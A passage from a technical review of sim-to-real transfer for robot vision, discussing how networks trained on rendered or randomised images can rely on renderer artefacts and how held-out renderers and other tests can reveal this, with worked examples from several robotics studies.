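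In one of his examples, the designer knows only that a sensor returns some value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction, but the simulation has to return a particular number. If it always returns 7, a controller can come to depend on the 7, which has no basis in reality. If the way the simulation picks the number changes from trial to trial, the controller can depend only on the range. Similarly, in images, the presence of an object's outline belongs to the base set, but a constant outline width of exactly one pixel is an implementation aspect.

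Implementation aspects become part of ξ if the designer varies them and stay in φ if the designer overlooks them. Jakobi thought identifying these aspects was the hardest part of the method, because most arise as by-products of the modelling and "can be quite subtle and hard to spot". His own simulations consisted largely of look-up tables, so he could hope to list everything in them. A modern renderer involves far more fixed choices, many of which the user may not know about.

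Jakobi tested the method on two robots. One performed a simple memory task, and the other used vision to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle under very noisy conditions. He reports that controllers that were reliable in simulation were also very robust on the real robots.

Jakobi's later paper *Running Across the Reality Gap* applied the method to an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors. The simulated physics was wrong in places. For instance, a leg in the air still helped to move the robot, though less the higher it was. The fastest way to move forwards under this rule was to sweep some legs backwards near the ground while lifting the returning legs as high as possible, which also works on a real floor. Jakobi reported that the controllers transferred to the real robot without any loss of the behaviour. An error in a simulation is therefore harmless if the behaviour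 that exploits it is also right in reality. The bright spot on the mug is harmful because following it leads to the wrong grasp.

### Irrelevant features in reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues trained a Sonic agent on the scoreboard alone, which is the clearest evidence that an agent can learn from an irrelevant part of an image. Covering the scoreboard improved performance on new levels by two to three times the standard deviation between runs, so the agents with the full view had been using it, and this made them perform worse on those levels. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as the character advances and so indicate progress. But the scoreboard and clouds are not renderer artefacts, so the result supports the argument only by analogy.

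Song and colleagues also built artificial tasks in which the irrelevant part is easy to control. The agent's observation in level i is

o_i(s) = h( f(s), g_i(s) )

where f gives the useful features, which are the same in all levels, g_i gives irrelevant features that differ from level to level, and h combines the two. The task itself never changes.

In the simplest version the best action is a linear function of the state, P·s. The agent doesn't see s directly. It sees two scrambled copies of s side by side, W_c·s and W_i·s, where W_c is the same in every level and W_i is different in each. The matrices preserve all the information, so W_cᵀW_c and W_iᵀW_i both equal the identity. If the agent trains on a single level, every policy of the form

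action = α · P W_cᵀ (W_c s) + (1 − α) · P W_iᵀ (W_i s)

is optimal, because each term recovers s and the two add up to P·s. Only α = 1 is optimal across all levels. In a new level with a different matrix W_j, the second term becomes an essentially random vector.

Training with one renderer corresponds to training on a single level. A million scenes with random textures vary s and ξ widely but include only one value of φ, so the data do not determine α. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general point that many policies may fit the observations while few capture how the task works.

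For a one-step task with squared error and weights that start at zero, gradient descent updates the two copies equally and ends at the policy with α = 1/2. Half of the action comes from the irrelevant copy, even though it is no more informative than the useful one. Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent also cannot remove the irrelevant part in the one-step case when the starting weights are random. In their experiments on longer tasks, the gap in performance between training and new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant values. Adding more layers or making them wider narrowed the gap.

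A further test suggests that randomising φ might help. Song and colleagues showed convolutional networks only the irrelevant features g_i, so a network could succeed only by learning each level's features separately. A small network did this for 30 levels but not for 50. A second design succeeded with 2 levels but not 5, and a larger version of it failed even with 2. If renderers behaved like these levels, training on a handful of them might make their artefacts useless to some networks. But each g_i was an unrelated random function, whereas real renderers share a lot. Several may load the same mesh with the same reflection in its texture, and training on all of them would not remove that shortcut.

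A drop in score alone is weaker evidence. Song and colleagues also trained sixteen network designs on 100 levels of the game CoinRun. All scored 9 or 10 points on those levels, and between 2.5 and 6.5 on new ones. The new levels differ in both layout and appearance, so we can't tell from these scores what the networks had relied on.

### Seams around pasted objects

Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) ran into a similar problem in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, with images made without a renderer. They wanted to detect particular household products, such as one brand of rice, without labelling photographs by hand. They cut the products out of photographs, pasted them at random places onto photographs of indoor scenes, and trained a detector on the results. They then tested it on real kitchen scenes.

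Both the products and the backgrounds came from real cameras. Pasting added a seam around each product, along with some mismatches in lighting and size. Dwibedi and colleagues argue that the detector learned to look for the seams and often neglected the products' appearance. They tried several ways of blending the edges into the background, and scored each detector by mean average precision, out of 100:

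| Training images | Score on real kitchens |
|---|---|
| No blending | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blurring of the edges | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending, which smooths edges and shifts the lighting | 58.4 |
| Mixture of blending methods | 72.4 |
| Mixture, with each scene repeated under different methods | 73.7 |
| The same, plus unlabelled distracting objects | 76.2 |

The mixture of blending methods scored higher than any single method. If only the quality of the blending mattered, the mixture should score somewhere between the best and worst methods. Its higher score suggests that variation in the seams helped, as expected from the argument about φ. A blending method is part of φ when every image uses it and part of ξ when it varies. Repeating a scene with different blending also creates pairs of images that have the same products in the same places and the same correct output, but different edges.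 Such pairs are missing when φ is fixed.

*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) distinguishes domain randomisation, which can change how an image is produced, from data augmentation, which can only alter the finished image. Varying how a product is blended into the picture changes how the image is produced. An ordinary augmentation applied afterwards, such as a change of brightness, leaves the seam where it was.

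Still, the scores do not prove that the detectors used the seams. Dwibedi and colleagues do not report a direct test, such as pasting a patch of plain background into a photograph and checking whether the detector reports a product there. Poisson blending also changes how the products look. Used alone, it cut the score for the rice from 57.7 to 20.7 but raised the score for a box of popcorn from 59.0 to 73.5. The mixture may therefore have helped partly by showing the products in more varied light. The gain from repeating scenes is only 1.3 points, and Dwibedi and colleagues do not estimate how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

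A seam shows that there is a product but not which one, so the detector still needs the product's appearance to identify it. Blending methods leave different traces, but all leave some trace, so a detector could in principle learn to recognise several kinds of seam. The distracting objects also have seams, but the correct output for them is "no product", so a seam no longer means there is a product to detect. Including these objects added 2.5 points, though some of the gain may come from making the training scenes more cluttered, which also helped the detectors of Tobin and colleagues.

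Dwibedi and colleagues also conclude that these detectors depend mostly on local detail and little on where in a room an object sits. They placed objects at random, so cups could float in mid-air, but their method still scored much higher than an earlier one that put objects on plausible surfaces (76.2 against 51.7). The two methods used different background photographs, so placement may not account for all of the difference. Training on real kitchen images gave 86.3, so the repaired pasted images did not match real ones. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) still used the approach as a strong baseline for five detectors, one of them a transformer, and again tuned the blending method.

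The experiments on depth and camera settings differ in how strong their evidence is. Rasool and colleagues changed only the missing readings, so the drop in performance shows that their policies relied on the completeness of simulated depth. Liu and colleagues' bit-depth test shows that the detectors depended on that setting, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible. Sudhakar and colleagues' attention maps come closer by showing the image regions a network attends to, but they don't establish that the network would fail without those regions.

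### What the theory of domain randomisation guarantees

Chen and colleagues derive their bounds by assuming that the real environment is one of the simulated environments, and their proof shows why this assumption matters. Suppose there are M simulated environments and training returns the policy with the highest average reward across them. The gap in an environment is how much less reward this policy earns there than the best possible policy would.

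The proof bounds the trained policy's gap by comparing it with a simpler policy whose gap is at most C in all M environments. Because the trained policy has the highest average reward, its average gap is also at most C, so its M gaps add up to at most M·C. No gap can be negative, so no single gap exceeds M·C. This limit applies to the real environment if it is one of the M, but the proof gives no limit for environments outside that set.

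The remaining step is to find a comparison policy with a small C. If the environments are clearly different, the policy can try informative actions until only one candidate is left, then act optimally. This takes few steps, so the gap grows only like log³ H over an episode of H steps. If some environments are nearly identical, the policy may never narrow them down to one. Chen and colleagues then use an algorithm that keeps exploring while it acts, and the gap grows roughly like √H. They also show that no policy can guarantee slower growth in this more general case.

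These strategies need memory because a policy that reacts only to the current observation can't work out which environment it is in, and its worst-case loss can grow in proportion to H. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. Otherwise, one bad move could be irreversible, and the gap can again grow in proportion to H. The bounds also loosen as the set grows, the first with M³ and the second with M^1.5.

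When friction or brightness varies continuously, there are infinitely many possible environments, and the chance of drawing exactly the real one is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that some share ν of the draws comes close to the real one, and that the policy earns similar rewards in similar environments. The main term of the bound is then divided by ν, so there is no bound if none of the draws are close to reality. If 1% are, the term is 100 times as large as it would be if all of them were.

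One could extend this model to cameras by treating the image as part of what the environment produces. The set would then have to contain an environment whose images are close to those of the real camera. Randomising textures and lights adds many environments to the set, but they all have the same φ. If the policy earns a different reward when the artefacts disappear, none of these environments is close to the real one, and ν is zero however many there are. The policy may still transfer if it does not use the artefacts, but the theorem cannot guarantee it.

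## How agents overfit to randomised images

An agent that masters randomised images can still fail on plainer images from the same renderer. Dai and colleagues found such a case when they compared simulated robot arms trained with and without randomised colours and textures.

### A reaching task for two simulated arms

The experiments used two simulated arms in MuJoCo, the Fetch and the Jaco. The agent had to bring the end of the arm to within 10 cm of a red ball, which appeared at a random position in each episode. The agent saw one colour image of 64 × 64 pixels at every step and was rewarded only for reaching the ball. Some agents also received the positions, angles and velocities of the arm's joints, while the others had to find the arm in the image.

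The Jaco task was harder than the Fetch task. The Fetch's ball lay on a 21 × 31 cm patch of table, and the agent chose directly how far to move the gripper. The Jaco's ball could be anywhere in a cube with 40 cm sides, and the agent set the speeds of six joints. The Jaco also looks much the same all over, so its pose is hard to determine from a small image.

Half the agents trained on the simulator's default look. For the other half, the simulator changed the colours and textures of the robot, table, floor and background at the start of each episode and at every step. The ball stayed red, the lights and camera never changed, and no surface was reflective. For each combination of robot, images and joint readings, Dai and colleagues trained five agents and tested them on a fixed grid of 80 ball positions for the Fetch and 250 for the Jaco.

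### Failure on the default look

All the agents did almost perfectly on the kind of images they had trained on. Most also did well on the default look, but the Jaco agents trained with randomisation and without joint readings reached only 65.0% of the targets there. Jaco agents trained on the default look, also without joint readings, reached 99.5%, so the images contained enough information to solve the task.

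Dai and colleagues expected performance to drop on real images but not on simpler simulated ones, which should be a subset of the randomised images. They conclude that an agent can overfit to randomised images. The randomised and simpler images came from the same renderer with the same φ, so this overfitting is to the distribution of ξ, not to the renderer.

One likely reason is that scenes as plain as the default look are very rare in randomised training. Suppose a scene has ten surfaces, and each gets a flat colour, a gradient or a pattern with equal probability. All ten would be flat in about one scene in 59,000. Each agent saw up to 20 million images in training, so at most about 350 would be this plain, and failing on all of them would hardly lower the average reward.

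After randomised training, Jaco agents that had joint readings reached 99.1% of the targets on the default look, so agents without them probably had trouble finding the arm, not the ball. If random colours usually make neighbouring parts of the arm look different, an agent can locate the joints by the colour boundaries, which the default Jaco lacks. Dai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

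Agents trained with one random look per episode showed the same gap, so the constant flicker of colours was not the cause. Jin and colleagues found, however, that changing the look every frame worked a few points better than changing it once per episode, both in simulation and on real robots. The size of the gap also varied between training runs. The best of the five Jaco agents missed about 20% of the targets, while the average one missed 35%.

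### Tests on changes that training never included

Dai and colleagues then changed things that had stayed fixed in training. The table gives the share of targets that agents without joint readings reached:

| Test | Fetch, default look in training | Fetch, randomised | Jaco, default look in training | Jaco, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default look | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.650 |
| Extra yellow ball | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.281 | 0.640 |
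| Extra blue ball | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.720 | 0.650 |
| Extra red cube | 0.775 | 0.913 | 0.274 | 0.636 |
| Dim light | 0.467 | 0.893 | 0.874 | 0.473 |
| Pixel noise | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.635 | 0.575 |
| Reflective table or floor | 0.447 | 0.972 | 0.734 | 0.429 |
| Camera moved 20 cm | 0.008 | 0.093 | 0.394 | 0.141 |

Jaco agents trained on the default visuals failed badly when the scene included a red cube or a yellow ball, and less badly with a blue ball. Yellow is a mixture of red and green in an image, so these agents seem to have found the target by looking for any large patch with a lot of red in it. That shortcut works as long as only the target is red. Randomisation can make the floor or the arm red too, and agents trained with it lost hardly any performance when the extra objects were added.

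The training images had no reflections, yet randomisation raised the Fetch's score on a reflective table from 0.447 to 0.972. A reflection adds an unfamiliar pattern to the table, and the randomised agents had learned to ignore patterns there. So randomisation can protect against a change in φ if the change looks enough like something that already varies in ξ.

The camera stayed fixed in every training image, with or without random colours, so an agent could reliably convert positions in the image directly into positions in the room. When the camera is moved by 20 cm, twice the distance that counts as a successful reach, an agent that uses this conversion will usually miss. Even the Fetch agents trained on randomised images reached only 9.3% of the targets after the move.

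However, randomisation did not always help. In dim light, with reflections and after the camera shift, the randomised Jaco agents in the table did worse than those trained on the default look, even relative to each agent's own score on the default look. For Jaco agents with joint readings, randomisation raised the score for reflections from 0.618 to 0.946 but lowered the score for dim light from 0.587 to 0.442. Dai and colleagues conclude that random colours and textures help with local changes, such as an extra object, but not reliably with changes to the whole image.

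### Inside the networks

To see which parts of the image the agents used, Dai and colleagues covered one small patch at a time and measured how much the network's output changed:

S(m, n) = ‖ F(x) − F(x with the patch at (m, n) covered) ‖

A large S marks the patch as important. The first maps were made by covering each patch with a blur, as in earlier work, but some agents seemed to mistake the blurred spot for the target, so the maps highlighted places that mattered only because of the blur. Covering the patch with the same part of an average image, computed over many test frames, fixed this. The average image roughly shows what the agent would normally see there.

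Even the corrected maps didn't always match behaviour. Among the Jaco agents trained on the default look, one agent's map showed a strong response to the red cube and another's showed almost none, but both types of agent lost over 70 percentage points when the cube appeared. The randomised Jaco agent without joint readings could locate the arm only by sight, yet its map showed so little response around the arm that it was easy to overlook. Such maps are therefore weak evidence about shortcuts unless a performance test supports them.

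The networks' filters also differed between agents trained with and without randomisation. Dai and colleagues adjusted random images step by step to activate a chosen filter as strongly as possible. For agents trained on the default look, the patterns were simple and colourful, and for the Fetch many were red. With randomisation, the first layer responded more to high-contrast edges, and the second to something like a red ball surrounded by blue-green.

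They also measured how orderly the filters were. A Fourier transform splits a filter into waves of different frequencies, and one can treat each wave's share p of the total power as a probability. The entropy

H = −Σ p log p

is high for a random filter, whose power is spread evenly, and low for a regular pattern such as a stripe. Across 40 networks, randomisation produced filters with lower entropy, particularly in the first layer, and with larger weights in the second.

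Another difference lay in the networks' memory. Each network had a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. Dai and colleagues froze this layer at its average values and tested the agents on the default look again:

| Agent | Randomised training | Normal memory | Frozen memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, no joint readings | no | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Fetch, no joint readings | yes | 0.983 | 0.658 |
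| Fetch, joint readings | no | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Fetch, joint readings | yes | 0.997 | 0.838 |
| Jaco, no joint readings | no | 0.995 | 0.919 |
| Jaco, no joint readings | yes | 0.650 | 0.422 |
| Jaco, joint readings | no | 0.995 | 0.943 |
| Jaco, joint readings | yes | 0.991 | 0.746 |

The randomised agents clearly used their memory, but the test doesn't show what for. They might have combined several frames to locate the arm or the ball more reliably. They might also have used memory to work out which random appearance they were seeing, much like the strategies in Chen and colleagues' theory.

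Dai and colleagues also compared each network's activations across the different tests. If a network ignores irrelevant changes, its activations from different tests should overlap. Randomisation raised an overlap score in every layer of every type of agent. In the recurrent layer, the score rose from 0.66 to 1.37 for the Jaco with joint readings, but only from 0.68 to 0.73 for the Jaco without them, which had failed on the default look. This small rise fits with that failure, but a single score per layer cannot show which visual information remains in the activations, whereas a probe might.

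Dai and colleagues expected randomisation to make filters more redundant, so that switching one off would matter less, but they found no such effect. When an agent was already doing badly under unfamiliar conditions, switching off a filter sometimes improved its score. They take this as another sign of overfitting to the training conditions.

### Policies that change with the background

An agent trained on randomised images may also learn to act differently for each look. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, using a 3 × 3 grid with two equally good paths to the goal. The agent saw its position and an irrelevant number ξ, either +5 or −5. After training on both values, it took the same path for both only 86% of the time. Since both paths earn the same reward, training doesn't discourage the agent from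 choosing between them according to ξ.

This is harmless on a small grid. In a harder task, however, an agent that treats each look separately has more to learn, and may learn some cases badly. To limit such differences, Slaoui and colleagues first define how sensitive a policy is to appearance. In the notation used so far, with x(s, ξ) for the image of state s, the sensitivity K is the largest value of

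D( π(· | x(s, ξ₁)), π(· | x(s, ξ₂)) ) / | x(s, ξ₁) − x(s, ξ₂) |

over all states and pairs of looks. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the images of a state under two looks differ by at most d, the action probabilities at each step differ by at most K·d. These differences also lead the agent to different states, and after t steps the distributions of states can be up to t·K·d apart. Adding up the rewards, with a discount factor γ that gives later ones less weight, leads to

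|J(ξ₁) − J(ξ₂)| ≤ 2·r_max·K·d / (1 − γ)²

where J(ξ) is the expected return under look ξ and r_max is the largest possible reward in a step. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, it rules out nothing unless K·d is below 0.01. But it does show that a less sensitive policy has a smaller worst-case difference in return between looks.

Their method therefore trains the agent to act on one reference look ξ₀ and adds a penalty:

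L = L_RL + λ · E_s E_ξ ‖ f(x(s, ξ₀)) − f(x(s, ξ)) ‖²

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, f is the network's last hidden layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent only has to produce similar internal features for two images of the same state, without ever having to act on the randomised images.

They tested the method on CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, with a random background colour. When the colours covered an eighth of the possible range, ordinary randomisation slowed learning. When they covered half, it also lowered final scores, which varied widely between backgrounds. The size of the range did not affect the agents trained with the penalty, and their scores varied less. For the same states on different backgrounds, the agents' estimates of future reward had a standard deviation of 6.2 with ordinary randomisation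 and 3.7 with the penalty. For agents trained only on a white background, it was 10.1.

In a car-racing game with the full range of colours, ordinary randomisation did not produce a competent driver, but training with the penalty did. This fits the idea that learning is harder when an agent treats each look separately, although the random images may also have made the training signal too noisy.

When Slaoui and colleagues tested the CartPole agents on grey backgrounds from white to black, neither method generalised to the dark backgrounds outside the training range. They did not use a second renderer or camera images. The penalty can also miss renderer artefacts, because it compares two images with the same φ. If an artefact is identical in both, the features that encode it are also identical and add nothing to the penalty, so an agent can have K = 0 for background colour and still depend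 entirely on the artefact.

### Regularities in random textures

Even random textures have regularities. The flat colours, gradients and checker patterns that Tobin and colleagues used have no wood grain, scratches or stains. If irregular edges occur in training only where an object ends, a network can learn to treat every irregular edge as an outline, and may then detect outlines in the grain of a real table. These regularities come from the program that makes the textures, which belongs to φ even though the textures belong to ξ.

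Randomised images also give different objects unrelated textures, whereas real rooms contain surfaces that match or have aged together. *RoboRender* (2026), which uses a video generator to make simulated scenes look real, describes ordinary randomised frames as visually incoherent and unlike real materials and lighting. It illustrates this with sample images but does not measure how much the incoherence alone affects a policy.

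*Applying Domain Randomization to Synthetic Data for Object Category Detection* (2018) provides some evidence that the type of texture matters. The study left out one texture type at a time from sets of 6,000 training images. Leaving out Perlin noise, an irregular, cloud-like pattern, hurt the detector most, and leaving out flat colours mattered least. The detector trained without flat colours even did slightly better than one trained on 30,000 images, so more random images are not always better.

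Random textures help networks work on real images, but even a wide set of them doesn't replace variation in what else is in the scene. In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), a car detector trained on randomised images scored an average precision of 73.7 (out of 100) on KITTI photographs, and 69.0 when trained without random textures on the cars. *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) found that, for estimating an object's position in real images, networks trained with distracting objects alone made smaller errors than networks trained with random textures alone, and training with both worked best.

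Tobin and colleagues also fixed the height of the simulated table, because a single uncalibrated camera could not otherwise locate an object. With the height fixed, the detector could convert a position in the image into a position on the table. This conversion would be wrong for a table of a different height, whatever the textures, just as it was wrong for Dai and colleagues' agents after the camera shift.

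### Realistic materials and varied lighting

Recent simulators offer far richer random scenes. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to open doors from colour images. The simulator drew realistic materials for every surface and replaced them about once a second. It lit the scenes with more than 5,000 panoramic images of real places at different times of day. The researchers enabled motion blur and automatic white balance, but used a single renderer in its fast mode throughout.

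They trained policies with less variation and measured how often each one opened unseen doors, with success rates in per cent:

| Materials in training | Varied lighting | Push, lever handle | Pull, lever handle | Push bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default grey | no | 10.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Random solid colours | yes | 67.5 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| A tenth of the realistic materials | no | 58.3 | 50.8 | 76.7 |
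| A tenth of the realistic materials | yes | 79.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| All realistic materials | no | 73.3 | 55.8 | 76.7 |
| All realistic materials | yes | 85.8 | 80.8 | 85.0 |

Solid colours with varied lighting bring most of the improvement over no randomisation. When the lighting varies, using all the materials instead of a tenth of them adds 3 to 8 points. Each figure comes from 120 trials, so a difference of this size for one type of door could be chance, though all three types improved. Varied lighting helps most with pulling a door open, where it adds 25 points for the policy trained on all materials.

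All the evidence suggests that these trials took place in simulation, though Xue and colleagues do not state this outright. The table represents 2,160 trials, an enormous number to run on a physical humanoid. Their simulated tests use textures held back from training, and the bottom row matches the success rates they report for the finished policies in simulation.

If so, the table measures how well policies cope with new materials in the same renderer, not whether they overfit to that renderer. Xue and colleagues attribute the advantage of realistic materials over solid colours to modern high-fidelity rendering. But those runs used the same renderer and differed only in their materials, and a test on realistic materials favours policies trained on similar ones.

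The policy trained with full variation succeeded on real doors in 83% of attempts, while expert human operators controlling the same robot remotely succeeded in 80%. It therefore transfers to the real world, but without real-world results for the other policies, it is unclear how much the materials or the lighting contributed.

The same problem affects an ablation by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLK*. They scanned a laboratory and an apartment with a phone and reconstructed them by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large collection of soft, coloured blobs fitted to photographs. They then rendered a humanoid's view as it walked around and handled boxes, and used the images to train a policy that started from π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model. For walking in the laboratory, they compared four training sets:

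| Variation in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Camera only | 48% |
| Lighting only | 87% |
| Both | 90% |

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that visual variation matters for transfer to the real robot. But they measured these rates in rendered images with varied lighting and camera settings, the same two kinds of variation they had added to or removed from the training images. The result shows that the policy learned to handle the variation it had seen. The full system, trained with both kinds of variation, walked to the right object in 20 of 20 real attempts in the laboratory and 19 of 20 in the apartment, but they did not test the three reduced versions on the robot.

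The contrast between lighting and camera also depends on how widely each was varied. The light could come from any direction and vary almost fourfold in intensity, while the camera moved by at most 2 cm along each axis and turned by at most 3°. A wider camera range in the test would probably have made camera variation look more important.

An agent trained on randomised simulated images can still fail on a real robot when conditions vary in ways the simulator nominally covered. *DemoFoundry* (2026) compared two versions of π0.5 on a task of moving a can to a tray, one trained on simulated images with randomised materials, backgrounds and lighting, and the other on realistic videos that a generative model had made from simulated scenes. Both training sets included changes in lighting. Under altered lighting in the real world, the first version succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts and the second in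 18. The randomised lighting in the simulator evidently did not prepare the first version for altered light on a real camera, though the lighting may not have caused its failures, since it also did worse with a changed background and with a green bottle in place of the can.

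## Detecting it by testing the agent on other images

Fresh scenes from the training renderer can't reveal that a network has overfitted to it, so a tester needs images made in some other way. Running the finished robot would provide them, but that is slow, can damage things and mixes the visual gap with the dynamics gap. Several cheaper tests are available, listed roughly from the furthest from real operation to the closest:

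| Test | What a failure indicates | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changed settings in the training renderer | The network depends on the setting that changed | Settings that nobody thought to change |
| Held-out renderer | The network depends on something that differs between the two renderers | Artefacts that both renderers produce |
| Same scenes, different images | The images cause the drop, not the content of the scenes | Scenes outside the matched set |
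| Recorded real data, no robot running | The network copes badly with real images or real outcomes | Errors that build up when the robot acts on its own predictions |
| Real camera, physical mock-up | The network copes badly with real light and optics, or with flaws in the mock-up | Differences between the mock-up and the real object |

### Changing one setting at a time

The simplest test changes one property of the simulated images and measures the score again, as Dai and colleagues did with lights, reflections and camera position. To detect overfitting to the renderer, the tester has to change something in φ, such as the number of light samples per pixel or the edge filter. For the mug with the baked-in reflection, the tester could move the bright spot elsewhere on the texture. A network that relies on the spot rather than the handle will then misjudge the mug's orientation.

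A drop in the score doesn't show that the robot will fail, because a real camera may never produce the change. The tester also has to interpret the drop relative to the original score. Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Vision-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Control*, trained five agents to move a simulated three-joint arm to a blue target using only images. Each agent's training had one more kind of variation than the previous agent's. They then tested every agent under all five conditions, with 200 attempts each. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the variations accumulate from left to right and from top to bottom:

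| Training | No variation | + pixel noise | + random starting pose | + shifted image | + varied arm length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 51.0 | 53.0 | 14.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| + pixel noise | 50.5 | 49.5 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| + random starting pose | 32.0 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 22.5 | 14.0 |
| + shifted image | 13.5 | 16.5 | 22.0 | 19.5 | 15.0 |
| + varied arm length | 13.0 | 16.5 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 19.0 |

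Pixel noise made no difference, even to the agent trained without it. New starting poses cut the scores of the first two agents by more than two thirds, but they change the scene, not how the renderer draws it. The last two agents had similar scores under all conditions, but this is weak evidence of robustness because they always failed at least 78% of the time, which left their scores little room to fall.

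### What a second renderer can reveal

A held-out renderer is a second renderer that the engineers use only to make test images. It replaces all the fixed settings φ at once with a different set φ′, so the tester doesn't have to guess which setting matters.

The test exposes a network's reliance on an artefact only if the second renderer lacks that artefact, so it misses reliance on flaws in 3D models that both renderers load. The second renderer can also add its own artefacts, which may make a network fail even if it works well on images from a real camera. The drop in performance between renderers can therefore be smaller or larger than the drop on real images. The test is more informative if the second renderer uses different 3D models and materials and simulates a lens and sensor.

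### OpenAI's pose estimator

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI ran this test on a network that tracks a block in a five-fingered robot hand. The hand has to turn the block to one target orientation after another without dropping it. The network, a pose estimator, takes images from three cameras and outputs the block's position and orientation. A separate control policy uses this estimate and the fingertip positions to move the fingers.

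Andrychowicz and colleagues trained the control policy in the physics simulator MuJoCo without any images. To train the pose estimator, they collected a million simulated states and rendered them with the game engine Unity. They randomised the materials, lights and image contrast, varied the cameras slightly and added pixel noise, but kept the block's colours close to values measured on the real block. They did not use MuJoCo's own renderer in training, so it could serve as the held-out renderer.

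They also collected 992 real samples, each with one image per camera, while the hand was turning the block. During these recordings, a motion-capture system located the block by LED markers, which supplied the reference positions. The estimator's average errors were as follows, with the spread after the ± sign:

| Test images | Rotation error | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Unity (training renderer) | 2.71° ± 1.62 | 3.12 mm ± 1.52 |
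| MuJoCo (held-out renderer) | 3.23° ± 2.91 | 3.71 mm ± 4.07 |
| Real cameras | 5.01° ± 2.47 | 9.27 mm ± 4.02 |

Both errors rose by 19% from Unity to MuJoCo, the held-out renderer. On real images, the position error was three times as large as on Unity images, and the rotation error nearly twice as large. The increase on MuJoCo was therefore only about a tenth of the increase on real images for position (0.59 mm against 6.15 mm) and a little under a quarter for rotation (0.52° against 2.30°). Andrychowicz and colleagues fairly describe the MuJoCo result as successful transfer between simulators, but it would have been a poor predictor of the error on the real cameras.

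On MuJoCo, the spread of the position error is larger than its average. Since an error can't be negative, most errors were probably small and a few very large. The root-mean-square error gives more weight to the large ones because it squares the errors before averaging. If the spreads are standard deviations, the root-mean-square position error was 3.5 mm on Unity, 5.5 mm on MuJoCo and 10.1 mm on real images. By this measure, the increase from Unity to MuJoCo, the held-out renderer, was about 30% of the increase from Unity to real images. A tester who looks only at average errors can therefore miss part of what the test found.

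The test probably missed so much partly because the two renderers had a lot in common. Both drew the same simulated hand and block, presumably from the same 3D models. The listed randomisations do not include lens blur, sharpening or compression, so a network that relied on perfectly crisp edges could have done well with both renderers.

### Calibration and label error

Some of the extra error on real images may come from errors in the reference positions. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention noise, hidden markers, imperfect marker placement and delayed readings. The motion-capture system is rated accurate to about 0.02 mm, but it locates the markers, not the block. If a marker is a few millimetres from its assumed place on the block, the reference positions are wrong even when the system locates the markers perfectly.

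We can estimate how large these errors would have to be to explain the whole difference between MuJoCo and real images. If they are independent of the network's own errors, the mean squares add up, so the label error would have to be

√(10.1² − 5.5²) ≈ 8.5 mm

To prepare the control policy for misplaced markers, Andrychowicz and colleagues simulated placement errors with a standard deviation of 3 mm on the fingertips and 1 mm on the base of the hand. They give no figure for the block, but even an error of 3 mm in each of its three coordinates would total only about 5 mm. Delays would add to the error, since a block moving at 10 cm per second travels 3 mm in 30 milliseconds. Label error could therefore explain a good part of the increase, but misplaced markers are unlikely to explain all of it.

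Camera calibration could also matter. The cameras stood about 50 cm from the hand, and at that distance turning a camera by 1° shifts its image as much as moving the block nearly 9 mm. The estimator would then misplace the block, though the other two cameras might partly correct the error. During training, the simulated cameras turned by up to 3° and moved by up to 1.5 mm. The paper does not state whether the Unity test images had the same variation. If they did, the 3.12 mm already includes calibration errors of this size, and only a larger miscalibration could account for the rest.

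Two measurements would help separate these causes. Averaging the direction of the error over the 992 samples would reveal any constant offset, which would point to the markers or the cameras. Measuring the error on Unity renderings of the recorded block and finger positions would show whether the real recordings contained harder poses. Andrychowicz and colleagues report neither, so their results don't show how much of the threefold increase is due to the look of the images.

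### Running the policy with the held-out renderer

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested the complete system by counting how many target orientations the hand reached in a row, up to a maximum of 50. In simulation, the estimator received MuJoCo images. The averages were:

| Source of the block's pose | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state or markers | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Pose estimator | 30.0 | 15.2 |

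They say the score is lower with images in simulation because the renderer changed. But they do not report a run with Unity images. The estimator also makes errors on those, so the change of renderer may account for only part of the 13-point loss.

On the real hand, replacing the markers with the pose estimator lowered the average score by less than 4 points. That difference could be chance, since each average comes from ten trials, with scores ranging from 1 to 46 with the estimator and from 1 to 50 with markers. Even with markers, the policy scored less than half as much on the real hand as in simulation, so the dynamics gap was probably the main limit. The control policy had also trained with noise in the block's pose and in its other inputs. When it trained without this noise, its median score on the real hand with the estimator fell from 11.5 to 3.5. A large visual gap can therefore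 go unnoticed if the rest of the system tolerates the errors, and it may reappear when someone reuses the estimator for a task that needs more precision.

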